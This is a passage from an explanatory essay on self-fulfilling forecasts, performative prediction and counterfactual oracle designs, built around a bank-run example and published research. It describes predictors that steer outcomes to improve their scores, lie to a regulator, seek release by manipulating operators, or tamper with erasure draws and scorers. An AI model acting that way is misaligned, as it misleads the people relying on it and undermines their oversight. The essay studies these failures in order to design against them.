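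People can also state a criterion openly, such as the scaffold's rule of printing the correct forecast with the least risk of harm, so that others can see the preference and dispute it. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either forecast comes true. Choosing the forecast that is better for humanity requires someone to specify what is better, which is the problem researchers hoped to avoid by building an oracle instead of an agent.

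The criterion is easy to state for the bank, but it would be harder to state for a forecast about a war or an election, and people would disagree about it just as they would about the goals of an autonomous AI. I still think the open criterion is easier to defend than the lowest-uncertainty rule, which also ranks futures, but by a measure nobody would have chosen for its own sake.

### How far a correct forecast can be from the unread answer

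Armstrong (2019) warns in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that people who do not understand the structure of the world very well have no idea where a self-confirming prediction might lie. He has also argued that such predictions can be arbitrarily bad. In his example, a perverse donor has written your charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and is willing to give anything up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, he asks you to predict the amount, then writes a new cheque for £1 less than your prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0. If he adds £1 instead, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

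The donor would have given a million pounds if nobody had made a prediction, but that doesn't affect either answer. The size of the adjustment doesn't matter either, since the accurate prediction is still zero if the donor subtracts only a penny. If he could also fine the charity, the accurate prediction would be the largest possible fine.

Accepting approximate answers does not restore the link with the unread answer. In the bank example, the response curve stays so close to the diagonal that every forecast between 0.146 and 0.854 is within three percentage points of being correct. A newspaper that tolerated errors of that size could print any forecast in that range, and publishing it would bring the bank's chance of failure close to the printed number.

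Armstrong concedes that real donors are rarely like this. Most donations come from deliberate decisions that a forecast would hardly change, and most self-confirming predictions are probably close to what would have happened anyway. He worries more about forecasts that give people new ideas. Suppose the owner of a million-dollar company that makes $100,000 a year asks an AI to forecast next year's profit. If the answer is zero, she may assume the AI is predicting a disaster and close the company, which makes the forecast correct. If the answer is $10 million, she may search her projects for the one gamble that could earn that much and put all her money into it.

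Armstrong's most exotic example is a forecast of £192,116,518,914.20. The number spells "SUPERINT" when its digits are read, singly or in pairs, as letters of the alphabet. This hints that the owner should build a superintelligence, which could then earn her exactly that sum. The AI could give this answer without malice, as long as it searched widely enough for self-confirming predictions and could recognise this one. Armstrong accepts that a simple system trained on past data would be unlikely to find it, but he fears that a system could learn to influence people gradually through ordinary forecasts.

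A predictor can also drift toward self-confirming forecasts without searching for them. If a man often asks a predictor what he will do next and tends to do what it says, his behaviour becomes slightly more regular. The predictor learns this regularity, and its next forecasts make him more regular still. A predictor may not even need a detailed model of itself to make self-confirming forecasts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* considers one whose only information about its own workings is that its predictions always seem to come true. It has little reason to reject any forecast, because whatever it predicts would seem likely to happen.

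### Harm without an aim

Medical predictions can lead to harm that neither the predictor nor anyone else is trying to cause. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows mathematically that a model used to guide treatment can harm a group of patients and still have good discrimination, the ability to rank patients correctly by risk, after hospitals adopt it.

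Suppose 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive for a year with radiotherapy and 10% survive without it, while 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive with it. A hospital that has always treated everyone trains a model on its records, and the model correctly predicts 40% and 70%. Because the treatment is gruelling, doctors then decide to give it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 50%. The patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated, and only 10% of them survive. The model still ranks the two groups correctly, and the gap between their survival rates has grown from 30 to 60 percentage points, so a check of the model's discrimination would show an improvement even though more patients had died.

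The prediction of 40% is now too high, and a calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would reveal the error. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the model will predict 10%, the doctors will continue to withhold treatment, and 10% will survive. The forecast is now self-consistent and will pass both checks.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that good calibration before and after deployment does not show that a model is useful. If the predicted rates matched the outcomes under the old treatment policy and still match them under the new one, using the model has not changed the outcomes. Their theorems show what can happen but do not estimate how many patients such models have harmed.

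Under the doctors' rule, 10% is the only correct forecast for these patients, so a better way of choosing between fixed points would not help them. A forecast of 50% would get them treated, but it would be false, because only 40% would survive. The hospital asked the wrong question. To decide whom to treat, doctors need to compare a patient's chance of survival with radiotherapy to the chance without it, and they cannot tell from a single forecast of survival that there is a 30-point difference between the two.

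## Accurate predictions and score-maximising predictions

A correct public forecast usually exists, but a predictor that is good at getting high scores may not give it. When forecasts influence outcomes, "lowest loss" can mean two different things. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) distinguished these meanings in the paper that, according to Kehrenberg and colleagues, began the field of performative prediction.

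### Two meanings of the lowest loss

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when someone uses the model. They call D the *distribution map*. In the bank example, the model is a single published number p, and under D(p) the bank fails with probability f(p). In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution of the data under do(parameters = θ). They assume the map stays the same, so using the same model twice gives the same distribution both times. This assumption would fail if depositors reacted differently because they remembered last year's bad forecast.

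The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = expected loss of θ on data from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. This risk is measured on the data that each model would produce, so a model can achieve a low risk by producing data that are easy to predict. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the stable model produces. Because this comparison uses the same data for every model, a model gains no advantage from influencing the data.

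The paper's first example is a biased coin with a visible mark X, either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θX, and the coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + μX + εθX. Here μ is how much the probability of heads depends on the mark when nobody forecasts, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the coin. Let μ be 0.1 and ε be 0.25.

Someone who fits a new model to data produced under θ will find that the best value is μ + εθ. The model is stable if this equals θ itself, which gives

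θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.133.

For the optimal model, θ also changes the coin. The expected squared error works out as 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at

θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when X = +1 | Actual chance of heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before anyone forecasts | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.2322 |
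| Optimal | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by five percentage points. It still has the lowest loss, because overstating the chance makes heads slightly more likely and the coin therefore easier to predict. The error grows as the coin becomes more responsive to the forecast. With ε at 0.39, the optimal model forecasts heads with probability 0.95, but the actual chance is 0.78. The stable model forecasts 0.66, which is the actual chance of heads under that forecast.

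Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that one can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how well every other model would have done on the data it would itself have produced.

### When retraining settles

*Repeated risk minimisation* is Perdomo and colleagues' term for the idealised version of regular retraining on the latest records. In the coin example, it moves θ from 0.1 to 0.125, then 0.131, then 0.133. Each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance to the stable value.

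They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

ε < γ/β.

The symbol ε now measures sensitivity in general, as the most that the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. The paper measures this movement with the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The symbol γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. If γ is large, the data determine the best model precisely. The symbol β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. If β is large, a small shift in the data can move the best model a long way. The condition therefore requires that a change in the model doesn't cause, through its effect on the data, an even larger change in the next model.

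For a single probability scored by squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that the response function has a slope below 1 everywhere. The bank's response function has a slope of 1.2 in the middle, so it doesn't meet the condition, which is consistent with its three stable forecasts. Retraining still settles for the bank, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the paper shows that none of the assumptions behind the guarantee can be dropped. If the loss is linear in θ, for example, retraining can jump between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the model's influence is.

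The same paper gives some reason to hope that stable and optimal models differ little. Their parameters are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. The two models nearly coincide when influence is weak (small ε) and the loss is sharply curved (large γ).

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed that this bound can be too loose to be useful, and that a stable model can even have the highest performative risk of all. In a simple version of their example, θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome z always equals 0.75θ, and the loss is θ² − 2θz. On fixed data the best choice is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and the model shrinks toward zero. But the performative risk is −0.5θ², which is highest at zero, so retraining converges to the worst model available. In their general version this happens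 whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, so the theorem that guarantees convergence still applies.

The loss in this example equals (θ − z)² − z², the squared error minus a bonus for large outcomes. The model at zero is perfectly accurate, and its risk is high only because it doesn't get the bonus. That might be a real failure for a business that profits from large outcomes, but it isn't a failure of prediction.

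The bank example gives a similar result without a bonus. The forecast of 0.5 is correct once printed, but its expected Brier score of 0.25 is worse than that of any other number the newspaper could print. Printing the forecast helps to create the even odds it describes. Retraining would not lead the newspaper to 0.5, though, because it moves nearby forecasts further away from that value.

### The best-scoring forecast for the bank

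Suppose the newspaper's predictor knows the response function and chooses the forecast with the best expected Brier score. The table splits that score into the forecast's squared error, (p − f(p))², and the randomness of the event, f(p)(1 − f(p)).

| Published forecast | Probability of failure | Squared error of forecast | Randomness | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
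| 0.032 | 0.102 | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.097 |
| 0.146 | 0.146 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.300 | 0.273 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 0.199 |
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.854 | 0.854 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.968 | 0.898 | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.097 |

The best score is about 0.097, at a forecast of about 3.2%. The bank then fails 10.2% of the time, more than three times the published rate, and the predictor's model accounts for this difference. Printing the correct forecast of 14.6% would make depositors more nervous and the bank's fate less certain, which would worsen the score.

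The rate at which the expected score changes as the newspaper raises p is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function. Call 2(p − f(p)) the accuracy term, because it is zero when the forecast is correct. Call f′(p)(1 − 2p) the steering term, because it comes entirely from the forecast's influence on the bank. At 0.146 the accuracy term is zero, but the steering term is 0.42, so a lower forecast still improves the score. The two cancel at 0.032, where any further gain in predictability would cost as much in accuracy.

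A forecast of 0.968 scores exactly as well, and the bank then fails about 90% of the time. With the slightly smaller chance of a rescue, the more alarming forecast scores better, as it did in the choice between correct forecasts. The best-scoring forecast is then about 0.97, with an expected score of 0.088, and it also exaggerates the danger.

### What a better scoring rule can fix

The same problem can arise under any strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein, Cooper and Hudson prove that for any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function for which that probability is the only correct forecast but another forecast has a better expected score. Chan had already proved a similar result for particular response functions.

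The proof starts with a world in which the event's probability always equals the forecast. A forecaster there would choose a number near 0 or 1, or whichever extreme the scoring rule rewards most. The forecast's influence is then weakened slightly, so that only one forecast is correct. The expected scores change only slightly, so the extreme forecast still scores best. For example, if a forecast of p makes the event's probability 0.045 + 0.85p, the only correct forecast is 0.30, with an expected Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). A forecast of zero makes the probability 0.045, and the expected score is also 0.045.

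The paper also proves that this conflict is the normal case, even though few events follow forecasts as closely as in that example. For a smooth response function drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is also correct is zero, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. The bank's formula shows why. At a correct forecast the accuracy term is zero, so the forecast can have the best score only if the steering term is also zero. That requires either that a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome or that the forecast is exactly one half.

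The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast influences the event. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the bound from Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most half the steepest slope of the response function. If a one-point change in the forecast never moves the event's probability by more than 0.2 points, the error is at most 10 percentage points. In their simulations with straight-line response functions, the error reaches this limit for slopes up to 0.5.

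The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, does better than the Brier score. Developers use it to train language models, in the form of cross-entropy loss. At a given slope, its largest possible error is a little under half that of the Brier score. For the bank, the forecast with the best logarithmic score is about 6.4%, and the bank then fails about 10.9% of the time, an error of 4.6 percentage points instead of 7.

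The paper also reports simulations with five possible outcomes. They used 1,000 random linear response functions, and for the 948 that gave results within the time limit, they found the forecast with the best Brier score. The average distance between that forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. The lopsidedness of the correct forecast was a somewhat better predictor of the error than the strength of the forecast's influence. Because the response functions were random, the simulations show how large the errors can be but not how large they would be with real readers.

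For yes-or-no events, the error in the best-scoring forecast equals the slope of the response function multiplied by a ratio that depends only on the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules built from exponential functions, which keep that ratio constant at any positive value the designer chooses. If she knows a limit on the slope, she can therefore make the error as small as she likes. For the bank, the slope never exceeds 1.2, so a rule with exponent 120p keeps the error within one percentage point.

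However, the stakes under such a rule vary absurdly with the probability. With exponent 120p, a small misreport lowers the expected score about 10¹⁷ times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one third. A human forecaster would have to risk losing millions of dollars in one case and a tiny fraction of a cent in the other, and an AI trained this way would have almost no incentive to learn about the low probabilities. The paper proves that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, because the disparity in stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

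The rule also leaves in place the preference between correct forecasts. With exponent 120p, higher correct forecasts score more, so the predictor would output about 0.865, an almost perfectly honest forecast, and the bank would fail with probability 0.86. A designer could reverse the exponential so that the lowest correct forecast scores the most, but she would then be deciding which outcome is better and building that judgment into the score.

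With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given strength of influence. A forecast over three outcomes can move in more than one direction, so the forecaster can shift her report in a way that pushes the true probabilities toward outcomes that score better while losing little accuracy. The error the proof shows to be unavoidable is tiny, about 1.3% of the strength of the influence when the influence is weak. Still, choosing the right proper scoring rule can't solve the problem in general. Language models choose among thousands of possible next words, so the yes-or-no case doesn't cover them.

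### Removing the steering term

Another remedy keeps the scoring rule but changes how training uses it. A *stop-gradient* makes the training procedure treat a quantity as a constant when calculating how to adjust the parameters. Applying it to f(p) removes the steering term and leaves only 2(p − f(p)). Training then lowers forecasts that are too high, raises those that are too low, and leaves correct ones unchanged.

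A newspaper that starts at 0.30 will therefore end at 0.146, as it did when it corrected its forecasts by hand. At 0.146, the full formula would push the forecast down toward 0.032, but the stop-gradient objective leaves it unchanged. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this kind of training converges to a correct forecast from nearby starting points if the event responds weakly enough to the forecast there.

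Much ordinary machine learning has an implicit stop-gradient. Suppose a model publishes a forecast p, the bank fails or survives, and the training procedure compares p with the recorded outcome y. The procedure treats y as a constant when it differentiates (p − y)², so the gradient is 2(p − y). Averaged over many banks, this is 2(p − f(p)), which does not include the steering term.

The result would be different if the procedure tried many forecasts, recorded the average score of each, and favoured those that did well. That procedure would come to favour 0.032 over 0.146 because 0.032 scores better, without modelling why it does. Policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, work roughly this way. So two newspapers with the same scoring rule and the same records of published forecasts could end up with different predictors, one accurate and one manipulative, if they trained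 them differently. Selection outside the main training loop can also restore the incentive to manipulate.

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe the difference as one between two games. In both, one player chooses the forecast p and tries to match a number q, while the other chooses q and tries to match f(p). If they move at the same time, the equilibria are the points where p = q = f(p), which are exactly the correct forecasts. If the forecaster moves first and knows how the other player will respond, she instead chooses the forecast with the best score.

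The same split appears in the study of *regret*, the amount by which a forecaster could have improved its score. Suppose the newspaper prints 0.146 about many similar banks and 14.6% of them fail. If those failures are held fixed, no other single number would have scored better, so the newspaper's regret is zero. But if it had printed 0.032, fewer banks would have failed and its score would have been better, so its regret is positive when the forecast's influence is counted. A learning algorithm that minimises the first kind of regret becomes accurate, while one that minimises the second learns to influence the banks in ways that improve its score.

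With a stop-gradient, the choice between correct forecasts depends on the starting point and the details of training instead of on which one is easiest to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer, although a newspaper whose forecast starts above 0.5 will still end at 0.854.

### More than one forecaster

A forecaster with little influence has little to gain from steering. Suppose a hundred forecasters estimate the bank's chance of failure, the newspaper prints their average, and each receives a Brier score for her own report. Each can move the printed number only a hundredth as much as a lone forecaster could, so her steering term shrinks by the same factor. Near the lower correct forecast, her best report is only about 0.2 percentage points below the true chance of failure. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction markets, in which traders bet on an event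 and the price serves as the forecast. If each trader has little weight, the equilibrium price is close to a correct forecast.

They liken this to a result by Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, who in 2022 introduced *performative power*, a measure of how much a firm can change the people affected by its algorithm by changing the algorithm. A platform has a lot of performative power if millions of people have no alternative to it, and very little if it is one of many small competitors. A newspaper that everyone reads can raise the bank's chance of failure by as much as 60 points above what it would be if nobody read the forecast. When performative power is low, the difference between stable and optimal predictions hardly matters. The worrying case is a single predictor that everyone consults, which is also what people have in mind when they imagine an oracle far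 more capable than any human forecaster.

Competition can help even with only two predictors. Rubi Hudson has proposed *zero-sum competition*, in which each predictor receives its own score minus the other's. Because both predict the same event, its randomness affects both scores equally and cancels out, so neither gains by making the event easier to predict.

Accurate and score-maximising predictions can differ when the forecasts inform a choice between actions. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to rescue a bank, which will fail with probability 0.3 if rescued and 0.9 if not. She asks a single predictor for both probabilities, takes the action with the lower one, and scores the forecast for that action. If the predictor is honest, she rescues the bank and the predictor's expected Brier score is 0.21. If it falsely claims that a rescued bank would fail with probability 0.95, but honestly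 forecasts 0.9 without a rescue, she doesn't rescue the bank and the predictor's expected score improves to 0.09. She never tests the false forecast because the rescue doesn't happen. Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010, and a later proposal was to have the decision maker sometimes choose at random, so that any forecast might be tested.

The regulator could also consult a second predictor that answers honestly, with each predictor scored against the other. If the dishonest predictor persuades her not to rescue the bank, both predictors give 0.9 and they tie. If it fails to persuade her, it loses by (0.95 − 0.3)², or about 0.42. Neither predictor can therefore gain by lying as long as the other is honest.

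This argument assumes that both predictors know the same things. If one understands rescues better than the other, it can gain by steering the regulator toward a rescue, where it has the advantage. The argument also assumes that the predictors don't collude and that their forecasts affect the outcome only through the choice of action. The last assumption is false for the bank whose depositors read the newspaper.

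Suppose the newspaper prints the average of two competing forecasts. If both predictors forecast 0.146, they tie. If one switches to 1, the average rises to 0.573 and the bank fails with probability 0.587. Both forecasts are badly wrong, but 1 is slightly closer to 0.587 than 0.146 is, so the predictor that caused the panic wins. The newspaper could avoid this by getting forecasts from both predictors of the chance of failure under each number it might print, and then choosing the number itself. Printing a given number is then an action like a rescue, and its consequences do not depend on what the predictors forecast about it.

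### Forecasts that pass every test

A good predictor can be defined as one that nobody can prove wrong from the record. *Outcome indistinguishability*, an idea from computer science, makes this precise using a set of tests. Each test takes a case, the forecast and an outcome as inputs. The tests are run on the real outcomes, and then on fake outcomes drawn at random using the predictor's own probabilities. If no test in the set gives different results on average, the real outcomes are indistinguishable from the fake ones by those tests.

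In 2025, Perdomo applied this definition to forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. An observer who saw only the record of a predictor that meets the definition might conclude that it was very good and had no influence. Perdomo's algorithm produces such predictors and does not require the response function. He also proves that, for yes-or-no events and squared error, they are performatively stable compared with any chosen set of alternative models, meaning that none of the alternatives would have scored better on the same outcomes. This holds if the tests include some based on those alternatives.

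But the predictor may still have the worst performative risk possible. In his example, the event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and one point less likely if it is higher. Switching at random between 0.5 and a number just above it again passes every smooth test, but has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecast of zero would make the event happen 1% of the time, with an expected squared error of 0.01. This is more troubling than the example from Miller and colleagues because the loss here measures only accuracy.

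Perdomo concludes that accurate forecasts are not enough and that a good predictor should steer the data. Researchers who want a predictor without goals draw the opposite lesson from the same mathematics, because they want to prevent this steering. The two sides disagree partly because they have different examples in mind. Schools forecast which pupils will drop out in order to help them, and a forecast that changed nothing would be pointless. But a low squared error isn't the schools' goal either, since a predictor could achieve one by making it certain that struggling pupils drop out.

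Perdomo notes that the loss function can reward good outcomes directly instead of accurate forecasts. That would at least make the goal explicit.

### Where stability falls short

Stability comes close to what "chosen for accuracy" ought to mean. It compares forecasts on the same data, so a forecast gets no credit for its effects. In the bank example, the stable forecasts are exactly the three correct ones, but only because the newspaper can print any probability and uses a strictly proper scoring rule.

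If the newspaper had to print the same number for every bank, the stable number would match the average failure rate and could be wrong about every individual bank. A loss that is not proper can do more damage. Giving failures double weight raised the unread forecast from 0.30 to 0.46. If depositors read that forecast and the newspaper keeps retraining, the forecast climbs to about 0.94, where the bank fails with probability 0.89. This is the only performatively stable forecast. The procedure did not reward the newspaper for causing failures, but a modest upward bias in the forecast made failure more likely, which raised the next forecast further.

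A forecast can also ignore its effects without being stable, as the unread answer of 0.30 does.

The reverse case is more serious for anyone who wants to use stability as a safety property. A predictor could choose 0.854 over the other correct forecasts because it would benefit from the bank's collapse, and it would still be stable and pass Perdomo's tests.

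## Counterfactual oracles

If a predictor is scored on a forecast that depositors have read, it can raise its score by influencing them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed scoring only forecasts that nobody has read. An oracle scored this way is called a *counterfactual oracle*.

Counterfactual oracle designs make pessimistic assumptions about the system they are meant to control. The oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which would bring it the highest possible reward. If it receives its reward after people read the answer, it will choose the answer that gets it released. If the operators always switch it off before anyone reads the answer, it has no reason to manipulate them, but it also has no reason to answer well.

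### Erasing answers at random

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to hide a few answers at random and reward the oracle only for those. For the newspaper, it would work like this:

1. The newspaper asks for the probability that the bank will fail this month, and the oracle outputs a number.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Suppose it erases one answer in a hundred.
3. If the draw spares the answer, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero. Only then does the newspaper read the number and print it.
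4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automatic system stores the number, waits for the month to end, checks a source chosen in advance to learn whether the bank failed, and scores the oracle.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where o is the oracle's answer, F is what actually happens, S is a strictly proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if an erasure occurred and 0 if not.

Let S be one minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. After an erasure the bank fails with probability 0.30, so the oracle's expected reward is

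0.01 × [0.79 − (o − 0.30)²].

This is highest at o = 0.30. The response function f does not appear in the formula, because the depositors never react to an answer that earns a reward. A forecast of 0.032 had the best expected Brier score when depositors read it, but here it is 27 percentage points too low. The erasure rate multiplies the reward for every answer equally, so the best answer would still be 0.30 if the draw erased half of the answers.

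In general, the oracle does best by reporting E(F | E), the expected value of F given that an erasure occurs. This equals the unread answer only if the hidden answer has no effect on F and the draw is independent of the question. If the editors erased only answers about banks that worried them, the oracle would learn the failure rate of those banks.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the design as a coin toss between two modes. In "read mode" the oracle can influence the world but cannot earn a reward, and in "reward mode" it can earn a reward but cannot influence the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the same idea with two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy, while the reward depends only on the other.

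### A version without rewards

The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the oracle needs a reward function, or whether a system that predicts the next item in a sequence would be enough. Armstrong replied that a sequence predictor would work. Whenever the operators erase a prediction, they add a special marker to the record of observations the predictor receives. The predictor must always give its best prediction of the next observation assuming that the marker comes next, whether or not it does.

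The newspaper's predictor would see a history of banks, published forecasts, erasures and failures. It would answer 0.30 for this bank with the marker added. Without the marker, it would have to find a self-consistent prediction, which could be 0.146, 0.5 or 0.854. Armstrong suggests comparing the two answers to see how manipulative a forecast could be. The difference would be 15 points if the predictor found the lowest self-consistent prediction and 55 if it found the highest. A small difference is limited evidence of safety, because a predictor could find a self-consistent prediction close to the answer given with the marker even if another were far from it.

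Even if the record has no marker, a predictor with a causal model of the world can work out what would happen given an erasure.

### What the bank gains and loses

The oracle answers 0.30, and the newspaper prints it 99 times out of 100. When it does, the bank fails with probability f(0.30), or about 0.273, so the forecast is 2.7 percentage points too high.

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Only one answer is correct, so nobody has to choose between fixed points, the predictions that would come true if published. The oracle's score also doesn't improve if its answer makes, for example, a bank more or less likely to fail. Armstrong points out that the answer is easy to interpret as well, because it describes a world in which nobody saw it.

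The error is small only because these depositors react mildly to a forecast of 0.30. Suppose the depositors at another bank withdraw their money if they read a forecast above 0.25. The bank then fails with probability 0.90, compared with 0.30 if no forecast is published. The counterfactual oracle answers 0.30, the newspaper prints it, and the withdrawals will probably ruin the bank, though the oracle had no incentive to cause this. The printed forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 the newspaper would get by printing 0.5 for every bank. The oracle will never correct this error, because it learns only from banks whose depositors saw no forecast.

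A large gap can also be welcome. If the unread answer is 0.9, the regulator, who acts on forecasts of one half or more, would rescue the bank, and its probability of failure would fall to 0.1. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle to identify future risks want self-defeating predictions. The unread answer suits the regulator because it predicts what will happen if she does nothing, but it suits a depositor poorly because he wants to know what will happen now that everyone has read the newspaper.

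Heitzig (2026) raises this objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, arguing that an answer which assumes nobody will read it "describes the wrong world", because someone who asks a question and reads the answer was never in a situation where she would not learn it. Questions of the form "if you were to output q" avoid the objection because they are about a world in which people read q.

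Heitzig's own remedy is to report a range of probabilities instead of a single number. In the simplest version, the range runs from the answer that would be correct if nobody read it to the fixed point reached by repeatedly correcting that answer. For the bank, that is 0.146 to 0.30. This rule determines the range, so the oracle has no choice to make. Whichever number in the range the depositors adopt, the resulting chance of failure is also in the range, so acting on the answer cannot make it false. This assumes that depositors never react more extremely to a range than to the single numbers within it.

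The range leaves out 0.854, which is also self-consistent. Heitzig defends this on the grounds that a reader who starts from the unread answer would never reach it. A second version includes every fixed point, but for this bank it would run from 0.146 to 0.854, which is too wide to help a depositor much.

### The cost in data

If each answer has a 1% chance of erasure, the oracle learns nothing from about 99% of its answers. A newspaper that asks ten questions a day would get about 37 scored answers a year. After the first hundred questions, the oracle still has a 37% chance of having no scored answers.

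An oracle that has to learn the failure rate of banks like this one from scratch needs about 2,100 outcomes to estimate a rate of 0.30 with a standard error of one percentage point. Because it learns only from the 1% of questions whose answers are erased, it needs about 210,000 questions to get them. Even telling 0.30 apart from 0.273 with reasonable confidence takes about 1,100 erased answers, or 110,000 questions. Erasing more answers speeds up learning but leaves more readers without a forecast.

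Old records can make up part of the shortfall. The newspaper could first train the oracle on banks that failed or survived before anyone published forecasts about them, then use the hidden answers to keep it up to date. Hudson and Treutlein note that training on history alone could produce a different predictor, because hidden answers come from situations in which the forecast would normally have influenced the outcome.

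*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes an oracle that always shows its answers to real people. The oracle plans inside a model of the world where users always see a blank screen, and chooses the answer that best predicts events there. This makes learning the model harder, because the real records contain no blank screens. A possible solution is to learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them no more about the current question than a blank screen would. For example, days when the newspaper printed only a rainfall forecast could stand in for days when it printed nothing about the bank. A forecast about a rival bank would not work, because depositors might draw conclusions from it.

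### Restricting the answers instead

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits what the oracle can output instead of when it earns a reward. The operators write a short list of answers they believe are safe, such as "yes" and "no", and the oracle must pick one. People always read the answer, so their reaction can still make it come true. If the newspaper allowed only 0.15 and 0.85, the oracle could still choose between them, and either forecast would turn out almost exactly right. The design suits questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it, and the newspaper's question is not one of them. It mainly protects against answers long enough to carry a persuasive message, and even that protection can fail if operators combine answers. For example, if five bits is the longest safe message, two oracles that each supply half of a ten-bit answer could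 together produce a dangerous one.

### When hidden answers leak

Hiding an answer works only if readers don't get the same information from somewhere else. Suppose the draw erases the forecast about the bank, and the editor asks a second counterfactual oracle. That oracle answers 0.30, and the newspaper almost always prints it. The first oracle's hidden answer is then scored on a bank whose depositors have read 0.30, so its best answer becomes 0.273. If the editor always keeps asking the same oracle until an answer is not erased, depositors will read the same number that was hidden. The hidden answer can then be accurate only at a fixed point.

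Armstrong and O'Rourke anticipate this and forbid asking again after an erasure. Hudson and Treutlein doubt that operators would comply, because operators will want an answer to every question and may ask the same thing in other words. For example, an answer about the bank's share price would reveal much of what the hidden forecast contained. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design lets several questions share one erasure, with their scores added together, so the newspaper could hide all its answers about the bank at once, though somebody would still have to decide which questions are about the bank.

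The oracle would have almost no experience to draw on if, for simplicity, it assumed that *all* its answers would be hidden, including later ones. With one erasure in a hundred, ten in a row have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and users might behave very oddly after ten blank screens.

The same leak occurs when different organisations have their own oracles. Hudson and Treutlein imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer is hidden but people read the other's. Suppose two newspapers each ask such an oracle about the bank. If one oracle would answer 0.30, the other should answer 0.273, and the first should then answer 0.246. The corrections continue in the same way as when a single newspaper keeps correcting its own forecast. The two oracles agree only at fixed points, so using more than one brings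 back the problem that erasure was meant to remove.

The newspapers could share a single random draw, so that both forecasts are erased together. If they draw separately and each erases one answer in a hundred, both are erased only once in 10,000 questions, which is far too rare to learn from. A shared draw fixes that, but it requires cooperation from every organisation with an influential oracle. It also doesn't erase the forecasts of human analysts, which can influence depositors too. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that only a counterfactual in which oracles do not and cannot exist would remove these interactions, and that nobody knows how to train for it.

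### Influence without readers

The oracle might still increase its expected reward by influencing the draw. Suppose answering 0.9 doubled the chance of an erasure, from 1% to 2%. With one minus the Brier score as the reward, the expected reward for 0.9 would be 0.02 × (0.79 − 0.36) = 0.0086, compared with 0.0079 for the honest answer of 0.30. With the plain negative squared error, which Armstrong and O'Rourke mention as a common scoring rule, the highest possible reward is zero, so the oracle's incentive would instead be to avoid erasures.

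The operators can remove this incentive by making the draw with a separate physical device that never receives the oracle's answer. They also have to hide the result of the draw from the oracle. If it knew that people would read its answer, every answer would receive zero reward and it would have no incentive to be accurate.

The automatic scoring system is harder to protect. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle cannot manipulate it. That is plausible if the system only subtracts one number from another, but less so if another AI model has to judge a long written answer.

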